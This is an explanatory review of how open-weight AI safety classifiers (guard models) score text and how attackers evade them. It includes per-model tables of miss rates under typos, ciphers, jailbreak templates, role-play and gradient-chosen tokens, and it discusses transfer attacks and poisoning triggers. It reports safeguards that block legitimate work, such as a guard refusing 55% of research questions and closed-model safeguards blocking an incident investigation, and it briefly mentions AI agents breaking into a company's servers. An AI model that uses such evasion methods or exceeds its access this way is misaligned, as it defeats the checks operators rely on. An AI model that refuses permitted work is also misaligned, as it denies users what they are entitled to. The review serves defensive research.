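# Adversarial attacks on open safety classifier models

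## What open guard models do and what counts as evading one

A guard model is a classifier that labels the text entering or leaving an AI system as safe or unsafe. Most recent ones are small language models trained further on examples of harmful and harmless text. If a guard model is open-weight, anyone can download its parameters and run it. Meta released Llama Guard, an early example, in December 2023, and Google, IBM, the Allen Institute for AI, Alibaba, OpenAI and Mistral have since published their own. Chatbot operators use these models to screen what users type and what the chatbot answers. Developers also use them to grade the output of other models.

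An attacker can get harmful material out of a guarded system only if the guard mislabels some text as safe. Researchers disagree about how easily attackers can get text past a guard, and about what this means for operators who rely on guards and companies that publish the weights. Part of the disagreement comes from loosely defined terms. A guard can pass a harmful text because someone disguised it or because the guard would have passed it anyway, and a single published percentage can cover either case.

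### Where a guard sits

An operator can put a guard before the model, after it, or both. An input classifier receives only the user's prompt, so the operator can block a flagged prompt before the model writes anything. An output classifier receives only the response, and a transcript classifier receives both the prompt and the response. The model and its guards form a pipeline.

Prompts and responses need separate treatment because users mostly ask for information and AI systems mostly supply it. *Llama Guard* (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, 2023) uses one model for both tasks and switches between them by changing a few words of the instruction. *WildGuard* (Rao, Han and colleagues, 2024) adds a third task, detecting whether the AI system refused. In the paper's example, a user asks how to kill a Python process. A helpful answer and a needless refusal are both harmless, so a harm label cannot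 distinguish them.

Most "response" checks in the open guard families also read the user's prompt. *ShieldGemma* (Google's ShieldGemma Team, 2024) places the user's question above the response to be labeled, and *Granite Guardian* (Padhi, Nagireddy and colleagues, 2024) also gives its guard both texts. This matters for evasion because the attacker's own wording reaches the response check as well as the prompt check. If the guard read only the response, the attacker could influence its input only through what the model writes.

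Timing also constrains the design, because chatbots display their answers word by word while most open guards need the complete response. The operator must either hold the answer back or risk showing text that the guard later flags. The Qwen Team's *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes a streaming variant with an extra classification layer that labels each token (a word or piece of a word) as the model produces it, with a modest loss of accuracy. Compute is another limit, so OpenAI runs smaller, faster classifiers first to select content for slower review, according to its *Technical Report* (2025) on the gpt-oss-safeguard models.

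### From language model to score

A language model assigns a number, called a logit, to every token in its vocabulary. The higher a token's logit, the more likely that token is to come next. Guard developers turn the model into a classifier by asking it a fixed question with a one-token answer and reading only the logits of the possible answers.

The question comes in a template that contains a policy, the text under review and a request for a verdict. ShieldGemma's template quotes one principle, such as a ban on hate speech, and asks whether the text violates it, Yes or No. The template in *Shieldstral* (2026) has three fields: an instruction that sets the context and strictness, a yes/no query such as whether the content promotes violence, and the document. Developers fine-tune the model to give the correct answer after a filled-in template. For this step, Inan and colleagues had 13,997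 annotated prompts and responses and kept a quarter of them for evaluation, the Qwen Team had over 1.19 million samples, and *Shieldstral* reports about 54.1 million.

*Shieldstral* also gives the scoring rule in its plainest form. Write $z_u$ for the logit of the answer that means "unsafe" and $z_s$ for the logit of the answer that means "safe". The score is

$$s = \frac{e^{z_u}}{e^{z_u}+e^{z_s}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(z_u-z_s)}}$$

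and the guard flags the text when $s$ exceeds a threshold $\tau$, which *Shieldstral* sets at 0.5. Every other token in the vocabulary drops out of the calculation, and only the gap between the two logits matters.

Suppose a harmful prompt produces logits of 4 for "unsafe" and 1 for "safe". The gap is +3 and the score is about 0.95, so the guard flags the prompt. If someone rewrites the prompt and the gap falls to −0.5, the score drops to about 0.38 and the guard lets the text through.

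Whether the rewritten prompt passes also depends on the operator's threshold. A threshold $\tau$ corresponds to a gap of $\ln(\tau/(1-\tau))$, which is 0 for a threshold of 0.5, about −0.85 for 0.3 and about +2.2 for 0.9. At 0.3 the guard would still have flagged the rewritten prompt. At 0.9 the attacker would have needed to reduce the original gap by only 0.8 instead of 3. Operators still have a reason to set high thresholds, because harmless traffic usually far outnumbers harmful traffic. A guard that wrongly flags 1% of a million harmless prompts a day blocks 10,000 of them. Padhi and colleagues leave the threshold to whoever deploys the guard, and they measure detection at wrongful flagging rates of 10%, 1% and 0.1% for this reason.

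Guard models compute their scores in different ways. The ShieldGemma Team adds an adjustable temperature, which stretches or shrinks the gap between the log-probabilities of "Yes" and "No", and a smoothing term, which pulls the score towards 0.5. Neither changes the label at a threshold of 0.5, but both can change it at other thresholds. Padhi and colleagues add up the probabilities of all variants of "Yes" and "No", such as capitalised and lower-case forms, among the 20 likeliest tokens, then renormalise. Llama Guard writes "safe" or "unsafe" as its first token, followed by a list of violated categories, and the score comes from the first token's probability.

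The generative version of Qwen3Guard labels text safe, controversial or unsafe, and the operator chooses whether controversial text counts as unsafe (strict mode) or safe (loose mode). The gpt-oss-safeguard models write out a chain of reasoning about the policy before giving a verdict. Harsh, Sarmah and Pasquali (2026) compared 14 guards in *Benchmarking Open-Source Safety Guard Models* and took gpt-oss-safeguard's label from a structured answer that also contained a rationale. The operator controls this kind of guard mainly through the wording of the policy.

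All these designs put the policy and the text under review in one input. The person who wrote the text therefore controls part of the input that determines the verdict, and evasion exploits that control.

### The main open families

Seven families account for most of the research on open guards:

- Llama Guard, from Meta, labels prompts and responses and names the categories they violate; the version that Harsh and colleagues tested in 2026, Llama Guard 4, has 12 billion parameters and 14 hazard categories.
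- ShieldGemma, from Google, answers Yes or No for one type of harm at a time, with text models of 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters from 2024, while its successor, *ShieldGemma 2* (2025), moderates images.
- WildGuard, a 7-billion-parameter model that the Allen Institute for AI released in 2024, labels harm in prompts, harm in responses, and refusals.
- Granite Guardian, from IBM, covers harm, jailbreak attempts (prompts meant to talk a model out of its restrictions) and answers that a source document does not support, and its newest models belong to the Granite 4.1 collection that IBM has announced.
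- Qwen3Guard, which Alibaba's Qwen Team released in 2025, comes in sizes of 0.6, 4 and 8 billion parameters and handles 119 languages and dialects.
- The gpt-oss-safeguard models, which OpenAI released in October 2025 in 20-billion and 120-billion-parameter sizes, reason from whatever policy the operator supplies.
- Shieldstral, now at version 1.0, is a 3-billion-parameter model for text and images that takes its policy as a plain-language question, as Mistral's *Introducing Shieldstral* (2026) announced on 4 August.

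More recent designs let the operator set the policy. Llama Guard already accepted new categories in its template, but OpenAI and Mistral built their guards around that ability. However, OpenAI acknowledges that a dedicated classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still do better than gpt-oss-safeguard reasoning directly from a policy.

### Four rates from one count

Researchers describe a guard's failures with four different rates, and an invented count shows how far apart they can lie.

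If a guard flags 600 of 1,000 harmful prompts that no one has designed to evade it, its false negative rate, the share of harmful texts it labels safe, is 40%. The false positive rate is the share of harmless texts it flags, so measuring it requires a separate set of harmless texts. If the guard flags 50 of 1,000 harmless prompts, its false positive rate is 5%.

Now an attacker rewrites the 600 flagged prompts, and 300 of the rewritten versions pass. The bypass rate is the share of originally flagged prompts that the guard now clears, which is 300 of 600, or 50%. Together with the 400 prompts the guard had already missed, 700 of the 1,000 harmful prompts get through, so the false negative rate under attack is 70%. The attack success rate is the share of harmful requests for which the whole system returns a harmful answer, so it also depends on the model behind the guard. If that model refuses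 560 of the 700 prompts that reach it and answers the other 140, the attack success rate is 140 of 1,000, or 14%.

All three figures describe the same attack, and any of them could be reported as the headline result. A bypass rate alone also makes weak guards look better than they are. If a guard flagged only 200 of the 1,000 prompts and the attacker got 60 of those past it, its bypass rate would be 30%. It would seem more robust than the guard above, although 860 harmful prompts would pass it.

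Rao and colleagues report that adding WildGuard to a model cut the success rate of jailbreak attacks from 79.8% to 2.4%. This is a large benefit against the attacks tested, but these rates don't show what share of flagged prompts an attacker could rewrite to get past WildGuard.

The 400 prompts that passed unaltered are plain misses, and the 300 that passed only after rewriting are evasions. Both are useful to an attacker, and plain misses require no rewriting. The two need different remedies. A lower threshold, a clearer policy or more training data may fix plain misses, but a guard that classifies unaltered text almost perfectly can still misclassify it after small changes. Testers can tell the two apart only if they first record the guard's verdict on the original text.

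### Fourteen guards on unaltered prompts

Harsh and colleagues made the broadest recent measurement of plain misses. They ran 14 open guards on 79,331 English samples, 43,393 labeled unsafe and 35,938 labeled safe, without changing any to fool a guard. The table gives the results for the six families above that the benchmark included. Its last column is calculated from the published recall (the share of unsafe texts that the guard flags) and precision (the share of flagged texts that are unsafe).

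| Guard | Unsafe samples missed | Safe samples flagged (implied) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard 4B | 16% | about 46% |
| WildGuard 7B | 26% | about 33% |
| Granite Guardian 8B | 31% | about 25% |
| ShieldGemma 2B | 55% | about 12% |
| Llama Guard 4 12B | 67% | about 11% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard 20B | 75% | about 7% |

(The confusion matrices in the same paper give higher rates of wrongly flagged text for several of these guards, 21% for gpt-oss-safeguard for example. Those do not fit the paper's own precision and accuracy figures.)

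The abstract's statement that large guards miss up to 75% of unsafe content is thus based on one model. The table suggests that the guards differ at least as much in how strict they are as in how well they tell safe text from unsafe, since those that miss fewer unsafe texts flag more safe ones. Harsh and colleagues give misses more weight than false alarms and therefore rank Qwen3Guard first. Its rank also depends on their choice to count its "controversial" label as unsafe. Had they counted it as safe, Qwen3Guard would have missed 53% of unsafe texts instead of 16%.

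The labels are somewhat questionable. About 85% of the samples, including every safe one, come from RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of web text. Harsh and colleagues labelled those samples unsafe when an automatic toxicity score exceeded 0.5. A rude sentence can exceed that threshold without violating the policy of a guard that targets weapons, crime or self-harm. The two large guards did much better on requests that researchers wrote to be harmful. On HarmBench and StrongREJECT, gpt-oss-safeguard caught 81% and 83% of the prompts, and Llama Guard 4 caught 92% and 93%. However, those sets are small, with 103 and 154 prompts.

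Labelling does not explain all of the missed samples. When Harsh and colleagues raised the toxicity cut-off to 0.7, so that only the more blatant web text counted as unsafe, gpt-oss-safeguard still missed two thirds of the unsafe samples and Llama Guard 4 missed half. On BeaverTails, a human-annotated set, gpt-oss-safeguard missed 64% of the samples and Llama Guard 4 missed 37%. However, Padhi and colleagues describe BeaverTails as pairs of prompts and responses with labels for the harm in the response, while Harsh and colleagues state that they evaluated only prompts. If both descriptions are correct, some labels refer to text that the guards did not receive.

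A mismatch between the policy given to a guard model and a dataset's definitions of harm can outweigh everything else in such a comparison. On OpenAI's public moderation dataset, the ShieldGemma Team reports an F1 score of 0.812 for its smallest model (F1 combines precision and recall, and 1 is the best score). Padhi and colleagues report 0.245 for the same model on the same dataset. The ShieldGemma Team put the dataset's own definitions of harm into the template and chose the best threshold afterwards. Padhi and colleagues used a single policy on dangerous content and took whichever answer the model produced, although the dataset also contains sexual and hateful text. Neither score measures how well the model resists attacks.

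### Adversarial examples and the people who make them

Evasion proper involves an adversarial example, which for a guard has a compact definition. Let $y(x)$ be the true label of a text $x$, with 1 for harmful, and let $g(x)$ be the guard's verdict, with 1 for flagged. Let $A(x)$ be the set of altered versions that the attacker may use: $x$ with a few characters changed, for instance, or a paraphrase, or $x$ with other text around it. Start from a text with $y(x)=1$ and $g(x)=1$. An adversarial example is an $x'$ in $A(x)$ such that

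$$y(x')=1 \quad\text{and}\quad g(x')=0.$$

The bypass rate is then the share of flagged texts for which the attack finds such an $x'$. Requiring $g(x)=1$ keeps texts the guard already misses from counting as evasions. The condition $y(x')=1$ excludes attacks that turn a dangerous request into a harmless one, which the guard would be right to pass. For images, researchers can often take this second condition for granted, because changing a few pixels doesn't change what the image shows. But rewording a request can remove its harmful content, so researchers have to check that the new text is still harmful, and a study that uses another language model to do this is subject to that model's errors.

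An attack on a pipeline must also leave $x'$ clear enough for the protected model to produce a harmful answer to it, and any output guard must pass that answer. Some attackers look for a universal perturbation, a fixed addition that works on many texts, and try to make it fool several components at once. Attackers can also craft harmless text that a guard flags, which would make a service refuse legitimate users.

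How hard it is to find $x'$ depends on what the attacker can see. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the guard's weights and can compute how each change to the text moves the logits. If a rewrite reduces the gap in the earlier example from +3 to +1.2, the attacker knows that it helped, even though the guard still flags the text. In a black-box attack, the attacker can only submit text and observe the result. Some systems return a score, which reveals nearly as much as the gap. Others return only a verdict, which is the same for +3 and +1.2. A chatbot user may know even less, because a refusal might come from the guard or from the model behind it. In a transfer attack, the attacker builds adversarial examples against a different model, often one with public weights, and reuses them on the target, hoping that both models make the same mistakes.

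Anyone can mount a white-box attack on an open-weight guard, and the attack applies directly to any operator who runs the published weights with the published template. If the operator has fine-tuned the guard on private data or rewritten the policy text, the attacker is optimizing against a similar version of the guard, so the attack becomes in part a transfer attack.

The last distinction is between static and adaptive tests. A static test set is a fixed list of attacks written without reference to the guard under test. The adversarial prompts in WildGuard's test set are static. Rao and colleagues held them out from training but generated them the same way as the training prompts, by recombining tricks found in real chat logs. A good result on such a set shows that the guard handles new instances of familiar tricks, or sometimes only that the test prompts had leaked into its training data.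 An adaptive attacker revises the attack in response to the particular defence. Since they can always begin with the static list, a static result is at best an optimistic estimate of how the guard will fare against a determined attacker.

Results from adaptive attacks depend on how many attempts the tester allows. Suppose, for simplicity, that each rewrite of a flagged prompt has an independent 5% chance of passing. The bypass rate is then 5% with one attempt per prompt and $1-0.95^{20}$, or about 64%, with twenty attempts, for the same guard and method.

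## Four views of what evasion means for guard models

Operators have to decide whether to run a guard, and developers whether to publish one, even if a persistent attacker can get most flagged prompts past it. Some developers and researchers argue that a flawed guard is worth running because it stops most people and slows down the rest. Others argue that nobody should call a guard robust until attackers who adapt to it have tried hard and failed. A third view is that AI companies should keep their classifiers, and anything closely resembling them, private. The organisations that publish guards answer that operators need to be able to test, adapt and repair them.

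The arguments for private guards and for open guards are the only ones that contradict each other directly. Several people and companies hold two or three of these positions at once.

### A flawed guard as a useful layer

Defence in depth is the security principle of putting several safeguards in sequence, so that an attack has to defeat all of them. According to OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025), the company trains its models to respond safely and adds classifiers to check inputs and outputs. It also reviews some content with Safety Reasoner, an internal model that applies a written policy. When OpenAI launches a new model, it often starts with strict policies and adjusts them as it learns about the risks in use. In some launches, safety reasoning has taken up to 16% of total compute.

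Even a mediocre guard can stop most of the harmful requests that a chatbot would answer. Suppose the chatbot refuses 80% of harmful requests and the guard misses 30% of them. If the two fail independently, 30% of the remaining 20% get through, which is 6% of the total, so the guard has stopped 70% of what the chatbot let through. But attackers look for wording that gets past both models. If the wording that fools the chatbot also tends to fool the guard, as many as 20% of harmful requests can get through, the same as with no guard.

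The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025), a review of the research for policymakers, says that current techniques "are all flawed, but layering them can offer much stronger protection against risks". It also cites some evidence that bypassing safeguards is becoming cheaper relative to building and maintaining them.

Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) argues in unusual detail for judging classifiers by how much effort it takes to evade them, though the classifiers it covers are private. It concerns people who might use a chatbot to help them make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic expects such a person to need dozens of answers over weeks or months, so one successful prompt is of little use. They need a universal jailbreak, a method that works on most questions in the field and still produces detailed,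 accurate answers. By this reasoning, the classifiers succeed if they make universal jailbreaks hard to find, even if individual harmful answers get through.

To measure how hard evasion is, Anthropic ran a public challenge in which participants tried to get answers to eight questions about chemical weapons past an earlier version of its classifiers. Of the 339 participants who succeeded on the first question, four succeeded on all eight. Anthropic estimates that each of the four needed at least 33 hours, and 50 on average. It cautions that the classifiers it later deployed may be easier to beat because they are smaller and are meant to wrongly flag less text.

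Only the person who finds a jailbreak has to spend these hours, because everyone else can copy it once someone posts it. For this reason, Anthropic treats publicly available jailbreaks as the most important threat. It pays outside firms to watch forums and black markets, and says it can often adjust its classifiers within one to ten days. An operator who downloads an open guard gets neither the monitoring nor the patches. Anthropic's evidence therefore supports classifiers inside a managed service much more than downloaded classifiers used on their own.

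The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, has built similar reasoning into a draft scale for rating jailbreaks. According to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, the scale scores a jailbreak from zero to three on how much capability it unlocks, how widely it applies, how easy it is to use and how easy it is to discover. The scale covers only cyberattacks, and the Forum advises against relying on it while comments are being collected.

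Some independent researchers also support layering. In *STACK*, McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2025) put classifiers before and after a language model and attacked the whole pipeline. They conclude, "Defense-in-depth works—but existing open-weight safeguard models are easily broken." An ordinary open language model, prompted with a few examples to act as the classifier, stopped the standard attacks on clearly dangerous requests, while purpose-built open guards did worse.

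Adding a guard as a layer of defence can also block legitimate users. The biology software company LatchBio tested open guards on biology questions in *Open Source Classifiers Do Not Stop AI Bioweapon Generation*. Llama Guard 4 caught 76% of the threatening questions but also refused 55% of legitimate research questions. Shieldstral tended to rate the threatening questions as safer than the routine ones, so changing its threshold could not fix the problem. This is one company's test in one specialised field, but it shows that the case for layers depends on ordinary accuracy as well as resistance to attack, because a laboratory would probably switch off a guard that blocked half of its work.

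### Robustness as a claim that needs testing

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) argue that most published evidence for defences of language models is too weak to show robustness. They attacked twelve published defences, including four detectors that screen text much as guard models do. Their attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the twelve, although most of the original papers had reported near-zero attack success.

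Nasr and Carlini's team starts from the history of image classifiers. For a decade, researchers published defences against adversarial images, and others broke them with variants of known attacks. This showed that defences should be tested with adaptive attacks and a large budget. The team thinks people working on language models have forgotten this lesson, since developers now often rely on static lists of old jailbreaks.

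A list of known attacks is a poor guide to a defence's robustness for two reasons. First, developers often use known attacks while designing a defence, so it may fit those examples and little else. Second, this does limited damage in most machine learning because future data will look roughly like past data, but attackers have every reason to use inputs that look different. Nasr and colleagues conclude that a test can never prove a defence robust. It can at most "fail to prove that the defense is broken", and only if the testers tried as hard as they could.

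Nasr and Carlini's team also assume that the attacker has ample computing power and knows how the system works, the latter a convention associated with the nineteenth-century cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs. They state that they are not studying how hard each defence is to break, which is what Anthropic measures. The two findings are compatible, because a guard that takes a skilled person 50 hours to beat fails the team's standard but may pass Anthropic's. The team also accept part of the case for layers, calling detectors a "useful—but limited" component because they block unsophisticated and opportunistic attacks.

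Several of these researchers work at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which all use layered safeguards or have pledged to. The paper doesn't commit their employers to anything, but it shows that the demand for adaptive testing now comes from inside AI companies as well as from outside critics. In *Next generation constitutional classifiers*, Anthropic similarly concedes that it expects attackers to find new strategies against its own classifiers that preserve more of the model's abilities. Its original system, called Constitutional Classifiers, judged prompts and responses separately. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) reports that two classes of attack could evade that design, and that the developers replaced it with one classifier that reads each response together with its prompt.

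McKenzie and colleagues apply the demand for adaptive testing to Anthropic's evidence. They accept that human testing may be a good stand-in for attackers of low or medium skill, but argue that time-limited testing "could severely overestimate system security". By defeating one component at a time, their own attack got past the pipeline that had stopped the standard attacks.

Mangaokar, Hooda and colleagues (2024) reach a harsher conclusion in *PRP*, that guards need further advances before they can be considered effective. They studied guards that read only the response, and found attacks that worked even without access to the guard. They also found that an automated attack designed for unguarded models lost most of its effectiveness once a guard checked the responses, which is the benefit that advocates of layering claim.

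The demand for adaptive testing is little help to an operator deciding whether to install a guard, because every guard's robustness is unproven by that standard and the alternative may be no guard at all. It is more relevant to what developers may claim than to what operators should run.

### The case for private guards

The clearest statement of this position comes from McKenzie and colleagues, who also hold that layers work and that static tests mislead. They recommend that developers control access to their safeguards tightly, "not exposing them or close siblings through open-weight releases or moderation APIs". (A moderation API is an online service that labels whatever text a customer submits.)

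Their reason is the risk of transfer attacks, in which an attacker practises on a similar public classifier and sends only the finished attack to the real target. This avoids the many failed attempts that may get an account on a hosted chatbot noticed. The finished attack is likely to work better the more the public model resembles the private one, so McKenzie and Hollinsworth's team also advise developers to train safeguards on proprietary data or to start from a base model that outsiders don't have.

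People who favor withholding a guard model's weights also want all refusal messages to look alike, because an attacker who can tell whether the guard or the chatbot refused a request can work on one component at a time. Making refusals identical hinders outside researchers less than withholding the weights does, but honest users lose a clue about why the system blocked them.

It is unclear how closely related two models must be to count as "siblings". OpenAI describes gpt-oss-safeguard as an open-weight implementation of the approach behind Safety Reasoner, and its tests treat the two as separate models. ROOST, a non-profit that promotes open safety tools, worked with OpenAI on the release and describes a closer link. ROOST's *A new milestone for open source safety infrastructure and transparency* calls the release "one of the core components of OpenAI's safety stack". By ROOST's account,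 OpenAI did what McKenzie and Hollinsworth's team advise against, whereas by its own account it published a related model, and outsiders can't easily judge how close the relation is. OpenAI also screens some biology and self-harm content with models like those behind its public moderation API.

No laboratory appears to have publicly given evasion as its reason for withholding a classifier's weights. Anthropic came closest when it removed some details from the public version of its safeguards report, partly because they included "information that could enable threat actors". That reason applied to a report rather than to weights, and Anthropic also cited commercial confidentiality. In its announcement, OpenAI gave no security reason for keeping Safety Reasoner in-house.

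Advocates of private weights also have to address the convention that Nasr and Carlini's team rely on. In cryptography, designers can publish the method because a separate key stays secret, and they can change the key if it leaks. A guard has no separate key, since its weights determine every verdict, and replacing them means training the model again. One could fairly treat the weights as the secret that Kerckhoffs would let a designer keep. But a stolen key compromises only the system that uses it, while an attack on one classifier may work on another, so secrecy protects a guard only to the extent that such attacks fail to transfer.

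### The case for open guards

OpenAI published gpt-oss-safeguard mainly so that developers could choose the policy, read the model's reasoning and revise the policy when it goes wrong. Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, says in ROOST's announcement that safety tools "should be available for all to study, modify and reuse". OpenAI's *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (2026), which introduced ready-made policies for the model, adds that developers who get capable open models should get safety tools with them. OpenAI therefore considers layers worthwhile and thinks at least some of them should be public.

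Mistral says it made Shieldstral's policy adjustable because no single set of categories suits every operator. A text that is fine in a tool for cybersecurity researchers may be harmful on a mental-health platform. Mistral adds that the model runs on a single graphics processor with 16 gigabytes of memory. A hosted service could also accept an adjustable policy, so this feature doesn't require open weights. Having open weights also lets operators test the guard without permission or a query limit, keep users' texts in-house and fine-tune the guard on private examples.

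Fine-tuning narrows the gap between the two camps. An operator who trains an open guard further on private data follows part of McKenzie and Hollinsworth's advice, although the original model is public.

The argument from testing has broader support. The Open Secure AI Alliance, which NVIDIA, Mistral and many other companies joined at its launch, exists to share open tools for protecting software and AI agents, according to NVIDIA's *Industry Leaders Unite in Open Secure AI Alliance*. Another member, the Linux Foundation, regards an AI agent as a system of models, guardrails and connecting software. Its *Open Models and Open Weights Are Foundational to Secure AI* calls for this scaffolding to be "open, testable, and auditable". Nasr and Carlini's team make a narrower request, that academics who propose a defence release the code so that others can easily attack it. They also argue that hiding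 effective attacks would leave developers with a false sense of security.

In July 2026 more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA, signed a letter arguing that open-weight models in general let people find and fix vulnerabilities. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* notes that Anthropic did not sign. It also describes an incident that advocates of open guards could cite. After OpenAI's agents broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, Hugging Face staff tried to investigate with leading closed models. The safeguards on those models misclassified the work as an attack and blocked it, so the staff used open-weight models instead. If they had controlled the safeguards, they could have changed the policy.

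Much of the debate about open models applies poorly to guards. Critics worry that people will strip the safeguards from an open chatbot and misuse it, but a guard has few dangerous abilities to unlock. OpenAI did test gpt-oss-safeguard as a chatbot in case someone used it that way, and OpenAI's *gpt-oss-safeguard technical report* (2025) notes that it was trained without extra biological or cybersecurity data. Both points concern misuse of the guard itself, not whether a public guard helps people evade a private one.

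Publishers can't recall an open-weight model after release. ROOST welcomes gpt-oss-safeguard as a resource that "can never be withdrawn or rolled back", so no company can take it away from the platforms that depend on it. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) treats the permanence of open-weight models in general as a problem for policymakers. The publisher of a guard model can release a better version but can't make operators install it, and attackers can keep studying the old one.

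No one clearly holds the view that secrecy does little to protect guards. ROOST says that "closed systems concentrate risk", but doesn't discuss evasion. The Open Secure AI Alliance contends that closed models do not eliminate misuse, according to StorageReview's *NVIDIA's Open Secure AI Alliance Launches With 35 Members*, but this claim is about models rather than guards. Mangaokar and Hooda's success without access to the guard would support the view, although their conclusion is about the quality of guards, not about publishing them.

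### The questions that divide them

The case for layers depends on evasion taking skill or time. If a few altered characters or a change of tone can defeat an open guard, it stops only people who don't try to evade it. Anthropic's figure of 33 hours doesn't show how hard open guards are to evade, because it describes a private system.

How well layered defenses work depends on how often a chatbot and its guards fail on the same text. Nasr and Carlini's team found that stacking detectors did not fix the underlying weakness, but McKenzie and Hollinsworth's team found that a pipeline still gave partial protection against their strongest attack. An operator needs to know how much protection remains after attackers adapt and how many requests the guards wrongly block.

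Resolving the dispute over private weights requires knowing how often attacks built on public guards also work on private ones. Withholding weights gives real protection if such attacks rarely transfer, but otherwise it may mainly keep out the researchers who would have reported the flaws.

Researchers also disagree about what a good test result means. A guard model may do well on a fixed list of attacks because it has memorized them, and human testers with a deadline may give up sooner than real attackers. Nasr and Carlini's team warns that the automated classifiers that grade attacks can also be fooled, so a reported success rate may be too high or too low.

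The case for open release assumes that training can largely repair a guard after someone breaks it, since finding flaws helps only if operators can fix them. *Teaching a Model to Read the Attacker's Goal*, a SecWest talk, describes using automated agents to attack a live guard continuously. The guard is retrained on the confirmed failures and on harmless prompts it wrongly blocked, and the new version is released only if its detection rate stays high enough and its false alarms stay within a set limit. Nasr and Carlini's team doubt that training on a fixed collection of attacks generalises. They note that in image classification, only training that continually generated fresh attacks gave meaningful robustness, and only against the kinds of attack it used. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 training methods improved but attackers still routinely found new ways through.

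Finally, an attacker could tamper with the guard's training data. Bengio and Clare's team cite research in which as few as 250 malicious documents in a training set made a language model misbehave on particular prompts. The research covered language models in general, but most recent guards are language models too. A guard with such a trigger could score well on every ordinary test and still let through any text that contained the trigger. Open weights would let operators search for a trigger, but the search would help only if they had some way to recognise one they had never seen.

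## Whether small changes to a prompt defeat guard models

Small changes to a prompt get it past most open guards some of the time, and many of these changes take no skill or special access. The most thorough evidence comes from *On Guardrail Models' Robustness to Mutations and Adversarial Attacks* (Bassani and Sanchez, 2025), which tested 15 models at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. Bassani and Sanchez altered harmless prompts as well as harmful ones. Without the harmless prompts, a guard that flags anything odd-looking would seem robust.

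### The test of 15 models

Thirteen of the models are guards: four versions each of Granite Guardian and Llama Guard, two variants of Llama Guard from NVIDIA, two sizes of ShieldGemma, and MD-Judge, which academic researchers built. The other two are a single general-purpose Mistral model used with two different moderation prompts. All have fewer than 10 billion parameters. Llama Guard models accounted for 87% of guard downloads from Hugging Face in early 2025, so their results matter most for systems in use at that time.

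The 100 harmful prompts come from a public set of blatantly dangerous requests. Bassani and Sanchez altered them in eight ways:

- typos, with one misspelling in each keyword;
- disguised keywords, which a reader can still recognise after someone has broken them up or respelled them;
- ciphers, with the whole prompt in one of three common codes;
- veiled expressions, meaning euphemisms and hints, which they wrote by hand because automatic rewriting often changed the meaning;
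- 84 jailbreak templates from online forums;
- role-play, with the request inside a story that contains further stories;
- programming tasks that contain the request in scrambled form;
- one, two or four added tokens, which a search algorithm picks using a model's gradients (the mathematical signal that shows how each change would move its output).

Only the last method needs the model's weights. They altered only prompts, so the test does not cover changes to the tone of responses.

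The measure is the false negative rate on the 100 harmful prompts. When a method has several variants, a prompt counts as missed if at least one variant got through. The averages in the first column come from the published figures for each model.

| Alteration | Average of 15 | Llama Guard 3 8B | Granite Guardian 3.1 8B | ShieldGemma 9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7% | 1% | 1% | 28% |
| Typos | 31% | 20% | 5% | 48% |
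| Disguised keywords | 42% | 32% | 4% | 64% |
| Veiled expressions | 30% | 32% | 6% | 49% |
| Ciphers | 92% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Jailbreak templates | 61% | 100% | 1% | 100% |
| Role-play | 39% | 15% | 2% | 33% |
| Role-play, reworded | 82% | 68% | 52% | 80% |
| Programming tasks | 92% | 87% | 100% | 93% |
| One added token | 45% | 54% | 13% | 61% |
| Four added tokens | 96% | 100% | 98% | 97% |

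According to the paper's abstract, a single adversarial token deceives the guards 44.5% of the time on average. The rate ranges from 8% for the smaller Granite Guardian 3.1 to 97% for Llama Guard 2. The average includes the 7% of prompts that the guards missed without the attack, and it assumes a white-box attacker. With four tokens, every model missed at least 81% of the prompts.

Attack success depends heavily on the number of attempts. In the template row, Llama Guard 3 8B missed an average of 10% of prompts per template, but each of the 100 prompts got past it with at least one of the 84 templates.

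These false negative rates include prompts the guards missed even without changes, so they make weak guards look easier to evade than they are. ShieldGemma 9B missed 28 of 100 unaltered prompts and 48 with typos. Typos therefore made it miss at least 20 of the 72 prompts it had caught, a bypass rate of at least 28%. The same calculation gives at least 19% for Llama Guard 3 8B.

### Guards that flag whatever looks odd

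Granite Guardian seems to resist typos and disguised keywords, but it also flags many more harmless prompts once they are altered. The 3.1 8B version flagged 1% of the unaltered harmless prompts, between 10% and 27% of those with typos, and 92% of those with symbols in place of some letters. Llama Guard 3 8B never flagged more than 2% of the harmless prompts with typos, but it flagged 21% of those with symbols.

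*Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a measure that accounts for both missed harmful requests and refused harmless ones. This "harm gap" is the share of harmful requests a model refuses minus the share of harmless requests it refuses. For a guard model, flagging a request can count as refusing it. When each keyword is missing one letter, Granite Guardian 3.1 8B has a gap of 86 points and Llama Guard 3 8B has 89, so the two are about equally good at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. With symbol substitution, the gaps are 8 and 69 points. Granite Guardian misses no harmful requests in that test, mainly because it flags nearly every request.

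On 200 harmful and harmless prompts written in one cipher, the 2-billion-parameter Granite Guardian 3 flagged every prompt and the 8-billion-parameter version flagged none, so neither model's verdicts depended on what the prompts meant.

Zhang's team found the same pattern in general-purpose models. Llama 3.1 8B refused 92% of harmful plain-text requests and 10% of harmless ones on the same themes. When the team replaced letters with look-alike characters, the model refused 99% of both and so could no longer tell them apart. In two of the four models tested, the instructions that standard benchmarks attach to such text caused most of this loss, since the models also refused harmless plain text that carried those instructions.

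Granite Guardian's good result on veiled expressions is harder to judge because Bassani and Sanchez had no harmless veiled prompts for comparison. They speculate that better training may explain the result.

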